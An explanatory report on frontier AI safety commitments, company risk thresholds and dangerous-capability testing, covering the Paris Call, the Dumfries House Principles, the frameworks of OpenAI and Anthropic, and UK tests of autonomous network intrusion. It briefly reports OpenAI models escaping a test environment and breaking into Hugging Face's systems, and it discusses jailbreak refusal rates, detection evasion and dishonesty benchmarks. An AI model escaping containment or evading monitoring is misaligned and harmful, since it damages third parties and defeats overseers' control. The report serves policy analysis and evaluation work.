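Few Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, but many made promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. They promised to set up teams responsible for safety, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and fund research on frontier safety. American companies had promised much of this in 2023. The Chinese commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds or of the promise to stop.

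France and India co-hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The companies' safety frameworks were due by then, but governments had turned to other subjects. More than sixty states, the EU and the African Union Commission supported the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not sign it. The statement was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and limiting its environmental harm, and the signatories also welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use. The summit did not produce the shared thresholds that ministers had aimed for at Seoul.

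India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France began his keynote there by discussing India's digital payments and public infrastructure for 1.4 billion people, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Companies at the summit adopted a short set of commitments on sharing anonymised statistics about how people use AI and testing models better in more languages. These commitments could be useful, but they don't limit what a company may build.

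The French AI safety group CeSIA objected to this whole approach in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), whose title plays on the Indian organisers' name for the summit's seven themes. CeSIA wants a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes safety standards for nuclear power and sends teams to evaluate and inspect. It accepts that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but argues that some verification methods would carry over. It believes voluntary principles are bound to be neglected, circumvented or ignored without such a body.

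### The Paris Call of November 2026

Frontier safety was again the main subject of a summit text on 9 November 2026, when Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft took part, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign the text. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

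Governments have published slightly different lists of who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had also signed at Seoul, while Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs were new signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatures, which may explain the extra governments, but the reason for Sakana AI's absence is unclear.

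The text has three parts. Under it, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Each participant accepts responsibility according to its role. All participants will share information about serious incidents and work on early warning systems. The text addresses the commonly cited risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

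The passage about developers is much firmer on some points than on others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations, and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets few outsiders evaluate its models today could argue that it need not change. They only "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from models whose weights are public. They "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, rigorous internal red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

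The promise with the least precedent is to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Scott, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), described this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. The official wording is weaker because it requires a company to be able to stop a model but sets no conditions for when the company must do so.

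The Paris Call lacks the central features of the Seoul text: it has no thresholds, no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, nothing about protecting weights from theft, and no deadline. It mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so companies that made both promises presumably still accept both. But the five newcomers on the Canadian list have made no joint promise to set a limit on risk. Fifteen of the twenty Seoul companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, are not on the Paris list.

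Stanciuc reported CeSIA's criticism that the Call lacks enforcement power, and also pointed to the absence of shared risk limits. Scott said that nobody has explained how anyone will enforce the commitments or how much they can achieve without the United States and China. None of the signatories seems to have answered CeSIA directly. On the day the Call was signed, Macron described it in terms of security "guaranteed by everyone's commitment" (in French, *l'engagement de chacun*), which is close to the arrangement that CeSIA distrusts.

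The text begins to answer CeSIA's objection. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could mean a good deal, but only in countries that have such standards. The Dutch version and the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also include "verification" among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian version does not. None of the three specifies who would do the verifying, so the objection seems to merit a fuller reply than it has had.

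### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

King Charles met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation then developed a text in confidential talks with participants and published it on 4 December, as The Next Web's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) recounts. Its ten principles amount to this:

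1. AI drives human progress.
2. Caution at the frontier is only sensible.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Whoever holds power over AI must answer for it.
5. People stay accountable for the gravest decisions.
6. The principles cover physical machines as well as software.
7. Designers should make AI safe, honest and transparent from the outset.
8. Society should divide the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
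9. AI should help to create fulfilling and dignified work.
10. AI should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

Few people would object to any of these. The notes beneath them are more specific. People should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in major decisions about health, justice, education or security, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). A human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or freedom, as Faisal reported in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). These points mostly concern how governments, hospitals and courts use AI, which the earlier texts hardly cover.

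The evidence suggests that the companies helped to draft the principles, and that at least one endorsed them, but that they did not sign them. Press accounts differ on this. LaCasse wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among the developers to "sign on", and Thesis9 refers to signatories, but Reuters, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), said only that the guidelines were "developed with" the companies. The publisher, the Ditchley Foundation, says in its announcement that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the principles, and does not mention a signature. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying that the company welcomes them. Faisal adds that the document has no list of signatories.

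The difference matters if someone later accuses a company of breaking its word. Campaigners and regulators can still quote the principles at companies that welcomed them, as Thesis9 argues, but a company could reply that it took part in a discussion and promised nothing. The Ditchley Foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Britain hopes to get a firmer commitment from governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

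### Measures in each text

The table covers the texts that contain promises or guidance for companies. For the Dumfries House Principles it goes by the ten headings.

| Text | Testing | Limits on risk | Security | Publishing and sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | None | Unreleased weights | Reports on major releases; work towards sharing risk information |
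| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Internal and outside testing | No thresholds | Weights, servers and data | Capabilities, limitations and risk policies |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Government tests before release (four developers) | None | None | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders; risk assessment before release | Company sets thresholds and stops if it can't stay below them | Unreleased weights | Safety framework by February 2025; capabilities and limitations |
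| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Red-teaming | No thresholds | Data and infrastructure | More openness about models |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Better tests in more languages | None | None | Anonymised statistics on use |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | No thresholds, but a means of shutting models down | Nothing on theft of weights | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; alerts about serious incidents |
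| Dumfries House, December 2026 | "Safe" by design | "Prudence at the frontier" | Not in the headings | "Transparent" by design |

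## Deciding in advance which risks are too high

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to say in advance which severe risks they would not tolerate. They set out these limits in their safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

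The main advantage of setting risk limits before a model exists is that the company has no launch date to meet or competitor's release to respond to. These limits do little, though, if the company can loosen them once a model gets close to them.

### From a named risk to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in unusual detail. For a biological weapon they run as follows.

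1. **Name the risk.** OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be both new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
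2. **Describe how the harm would occur.** Someone with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen. That person must choose it, obtain it, grow it, prepare it for use and release it.
3. **Set a capability threshold.** A model reaches "High" if it gives such a novice meaningful help. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a person.
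4. **Choose the tests.** Automated tests come first, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies with human experts can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the line.
5. **List the safeguards.** Staff match each route to harm with safeguards and decide how well each one has to work.
6. **State what happens if they are not ready.** OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model the instruction is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The advisory group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

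OpenAI's severity threshold is far higher than California's, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover Californian and European requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles California's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. Some of what both companies promise in their better-known policies may therefore remain voluntary.

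### One threshold in three wordings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for models that help people of modest skill or means make weapons. The wording below for Anthropic comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the wording for OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. Google DeepMind's wording comes from the September 2025 version of its policy, as quoted by METR.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) |
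|---|---|---|---|
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "uplift" |
| To whom | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| To do what | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional "expected harm at severe scale" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
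| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. Three companies could run the same tests on the same model, find that it cuts a novice's work from two years to one, and disagree about whether that is "significant" or "meaningful". Of the three versions, only Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, but the quoted passage gives no figure for it.

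The comparison in the last row matters because small increases in risk can add up. If a company compared each new model with those already on the market, including its rivals' models, every release could look like a small step, even though a long series of them could give a would-be attacker a great deal of help. A fixed starting point such as 2021 prevents this.

The companies differ more at the next level up. OpenAI plans to halt if a model reaches its Critical level for biological risk. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred specialists with the skills such a project needs. Anthropic plans to respond by extending protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and by advising policymakers on early detection.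 It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt stronger safeguards, good enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

In April, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the September version. According to a commentary on the Frontier Risk blog, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added a new kind of capability level and raised its security standard for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The commentary calls the update an improvement but its new governance section thin, and objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

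### What twelve companies' policies share

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. Every company describes safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and all but Naver cover the security of model weights. Agreement is weaker on the elements that would constrain a company most:

- Nine companies set capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not.
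- Nine give conditions for holding back a release.
- Eight give conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI, which all have conditions for release, are not among them.
- Seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

A company's promise to delay a model's release does not cover the months before the release, when thieves can already steal the model and staff can misuse it.

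METR counted only whether a policy contains each element, so a vague condition for stopping counts the same as an exact one. The count also uses the version of Anthropic's policy from before a February 2026 rewrite, which changed the company's promise to stop. The most common dangers in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

### Capability and risk are different limits

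A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A model has the same abilities whether a company gives it to ten vetted scientists or to the whole public, but the risk is very different. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how well the safeguards hold and how quickly society could respond.

Most companies have set limits on capability rather than the limits on risk called for in the Seoul text, presumably because they can test whether a model can explain how to grow a virus but have no comparable test for the probability of an epidemic. Europe's code of practice allows this approach. According to the passages that METR quotes, developers who sign the code must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has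 not yet reached.

The companies have risk thresholds of a sort, but express them in words rather than numbers. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". An outsider cannot tell from either phrase how much risk would be too much.

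An invented example shows what a number would add. Suppose a company estimates that, in any year, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use its model to cause an event that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

That averages one death a decade, although almost every decade would have none and a very few would have a thousand. Suppose also that the company has set its limit at 0.2 expected deaths a year.

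| Probability in a year | Expected deaths in a year | Decision under a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | Release, perhaps with fewer safeguards |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Release |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Hold back, or add safeguards |

If the company's estimate is ten times too low, the true figure is five times the limit and the release is a mistake. A further safeguard that prevented nine in ten of these events would bring the figure back to 0.1 without changing the model's capability. If the estimate is ten times too high, the company is probably paying for protection it doesn't need.

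A cautious company might allow for a tenfold error by requiring an estimate of 0.02 or less, and then the original model would not qualify. So the way a company treats its uncertainty can matter as much as the limit it picks. The chance of getting through ten years without such an event is 99.9% if the annual probability is 1 in 10,000 and 99.0% if it is 1 in 1,000, so a decade without one would give the company almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

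### Whether the limit should be a number

American regulators cap the rate of catastrophic aircraft failures, and nuclear engineers use event trees to calculate an accident rate, which they compare with a numerical safety goal. A numerical threshold lets outsiders check a company's reasoning and compare it with other companies. It also makes it harder for a company to finish a model and then decide that the risk it found is acceptable.

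Several critics think AI companies should be more exact. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarises an article published by the Federation of American Scientists on the frameworks' shortcomings, including "underspecified risk thresholds" and safeguards that are not cautious enough. India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, similarly complained about "limited quantitative benchmarks" in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

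The companies reply that nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving". Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its first policy required a safety margin, with tests that would catch a dangerous ability well before a model had used enough computing power to acquire it. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it did not think the science could support a precise figure. There are also fewer failures to count than in aviation, where parts fail often enough for engineers to collect statistics. Unlike aircraft parts, attackers also try to get round the safety rules.

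Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define even a limit that sounds numerical. One way for a model to cross it is to help double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reworded the definition in April 2026 because readers could not tell whether the doubling referred to progress itself or to researchers' productivity. Under a further revision in July, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company reasons that the trend may then simply continue. But AI could also be doing a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

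xAI and Magic rely more on numbers than most companies do, but many of these are scores on benchmarks. A model that answers half of a set of virology questions correctly has a measurable score, and the probability of an attack is still unknown.

The reply seems right as an objection to letting a single precise limit decide everything. Forecasts of AI catastrophe from experts and forecasting tournaments differ by much more than a factor of ten, and a factor of ten was enough to reverse the decision in the invented example. The reply is less convincing as a reason to publish no estimates at all. A company that releases a model has already judged the risk to be low enough, so it could say roughly what it thinks the risk is and how far off that estimate might be. Readers who saw a range from 0.01 to 1 would at least know that the decision was close.

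### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, used four levels of risk. The company had said it would not release a model that presented more than "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Version 2 dropped the two lower levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it applied the framework, and allowed the release of High models with adequate safeguards. The two rules are hard to compare directly, because under version 2 OpenAI rates what a model can do and then judges the safeguards separately. The release of a High model now depends largely on whether OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient.

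The revision also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune described this as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival already had. That description omits the conditions, but they are less strict than they look. Once a rival's release has raised the overall risk, it is easier to argue that one more model adds little. And because OpenAI's safeguards only have to be stronger than the rival's, the least careful developer can set the minimum standard.

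OpenAI also removed persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs, from the risks it tracks. It argued that the harms do not meet its definition of severe, that many of them need a response from society, and that it could handle them through rules on how people use its products. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but does not think that excuses the company from tracking it. The old Critical level covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that ran against their own interests, and an ability like that seems capable of leading to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's position is easier to defend for the weaker persuasion its models had shown by then.

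In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic at the blog AI Lab Watch thought version 2 was better organised than the previous version and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the critic objected that OpenAI mostly does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

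The first version of Anthropic's policy made the plainest promise to stop. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

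Anthropic had already loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to hurried work. The company also admits in its log of changes (2026) that it finished one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Two months later it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, but most of the changes gave the company more leeway.

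Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

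Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

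"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help terrorists make a virus, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would trigger neither promise, although the company says it will keep its existing biological safeguards. The conditions are also hard to meet. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether they apply, and clear evidence about what rivals will soon build must be rare. Anthropic has made no promise to stop in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

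The company remains free to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in April. The July text says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report containing that justification. New duties to publish risk reports and safety goals replace some of what the company gave up, since outsiders can at least see its reasoning.

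The collective-action argument is serious, because a pause by one company might well achieve little. But every other frontier developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic's answer is that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by laboratories and government measures that change their incentives. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind makes a related point about security, saying that it brings its full benefit only if the industry adopts it broadly.

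### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

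OpenAI responded by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and letting the rest continue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was one reason for these delays. Another was a separate incident in which other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

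On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. It also limited access to the most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

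This is some of the best evidence so far that a threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI had written the definition more than a year earlier, acted before it was certain the model met it, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security rules. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide when the halt ends, because the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August the update was still only planned.

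A threshold also depends on the company knowing what its model can do. The monitoring that might have caught the Hugging Face break-in was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

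## Testing models before they are used or released

Companies use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. These evaluations test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers normally remove the model's refusals first, to learn what a criminal could get from the model after stealing it or defeating its safeguards.

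In red-teaming, testers usually leave a model's safeguards on and look for ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model drop its refusals across a wide range of requests. OpenAI searched for these with automated red-teaming and strengthened its safeguards against the ones it found. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

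Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, allows a model's release if its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark is below 50%. A model might be able to break into a network and refuse almost everyone who asks it to, but still break into one unasked while pursuing some other goal. A reassuring result from one kind of test therefore can't replace the other two.

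### How an evaluation works

Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they need a substitute task. Hacking tests long relied on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player exploits a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was moving away from these puzzles because they are too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. AISI began to build cyber ranges instead, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out many steps in the right order.

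Biology is harder to simulate. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included questions about laboratory work, tasks related to acquiring a pathogen, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long tasks. Microsoft may also fine-tune a model on the ability being tested or have several copies work together. Both companies try to match what a realistic attacker could do, so the result depends partly on how skilled and well funded they assume the attacker is. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower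 bound on what the model can do.

Scoring is simple if only complete success counts, but partial progress can be informative too, and different ways of measuring it can give different results. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, points out that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of them, or 69%. Those steps would take a person only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%, because the later steps are much slower.

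Possible baselines include human working time and what people achieve with ordinary tools. Suppose 12 of 100 novices produce a workable laboratory plan with a model's help, and 10 of 100 in a second group do so with only a search engine. The difference could easily be chance, so the first group's result is less alarming than it would seem on its own.

The final decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra merely because it could not rule out the Critical level, which put the burden on showing that the model was safe. Under its own policy, G42 instead presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below that threshold. This saves a small developer a lot of work, but it is reliable only if lower scores mean less danger. According to the AI Security Institute,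 people at a meeting of government testers noted that public benchmark scores do not always measure risk.

### How much repeated attempts can prove

Models give different answers each time, so testers run the same task repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see a failure. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a good chance of at least one success:

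1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. Low success rates are therefore most worrying where an attacker can easily try many times and see at once which attempt worked. This is often true of hacking but less so of biology, where checking each set of instructions could take weeks in a laboratory.

Now suppose a tester runs 100 trials and the model fails every time. The true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row in roughly one case out of twenty:

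0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model fails every trial, the upper limit on its success rate at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 100 failures give a limit of about 3%. Ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% (the shortcut is less accurate for so few trials), while ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures. At $168 per trial, the cost of a typical successful run in AISI's latest test, 3,000 trials would cost about $500,000.

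These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. A broken tool in the test environment could make all 100 trials fail for the same reason. An attempt can also benefit from an earlier one. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the think tank RAND, reports that one model saved time and money by building on progress a different model had already made against the same target.

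The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, so even a high refusal rate is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak requests, eight independent attempts have about an even chance of getting at least one reply. The risk may be lower in practice, because real attempts resemble one another, a reply may be useless, and the company may close the account before the eighth attempt.

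### The UK test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far in the post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

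AISI had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own way in. Planted flaws can make models look more capable than they are. In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, every model scored near the maximum against a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero against a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

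GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429; an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% at 95% confidence, though the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker.

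The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) fully describes the conditions, which made the task easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others.

| Condition | Probable effect, compared with attacking a real company |
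|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier than with the public version of the model |
| Automated defences, but no security team watching or responding | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models some access to internal systems, though no login details | Easier, as if an attacker had already got a foothold |
| No internet access | Probably harder, because the models could not look things up or download tools |
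| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Mixed, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The setup error is the most awkward of these, because it blurs the difference between breaking into a network and moving around inside one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Without a security team, the test also couldn't measure whether the models would escape detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, another outside tester, provides some evidence on this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks but only 52% of evasion tasks, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Attentive defenders may therefore still have a reasonable chance of catching it.

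Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network. The two results need not conflict, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and AISI's models started with a foothold. The word's meaning matters because, under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical either by exploiting unknown flaws in many protected systems or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, mainly on the second ground. The results are weaker evidence that the models could break into many real systems, since Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

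### What outside testers need

First of all, outside testers need time. AISI could run the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra only from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Four days is enough to start a dozen 15-hour runs in parallel, but leaves little time to find a mistake in the setup and start again. France's evaluation institute advises testers with limited time and access to first work out which results would affect a decision, according to the AI Security Institute.

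Testers also need better access than customers get. If AISI had used the public version of Astra, it might have measured only how often the model refuses. To study a model's tendencies, testers also want its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside companies.

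Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving testers deep access, because a tester could leak a model's secrets. METR tries to reassure them by sharing information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename (METR, *How We Protect Confidential Information*, 2026).

Outside testers still depend largely on the company's goodwill for access. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to independent evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Europe's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside tests mainly as a way to confirm or supplement internal ones. That limited role leaves the company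 to choose most of the questions, and it may not think to ask about a danger it has overlooked.

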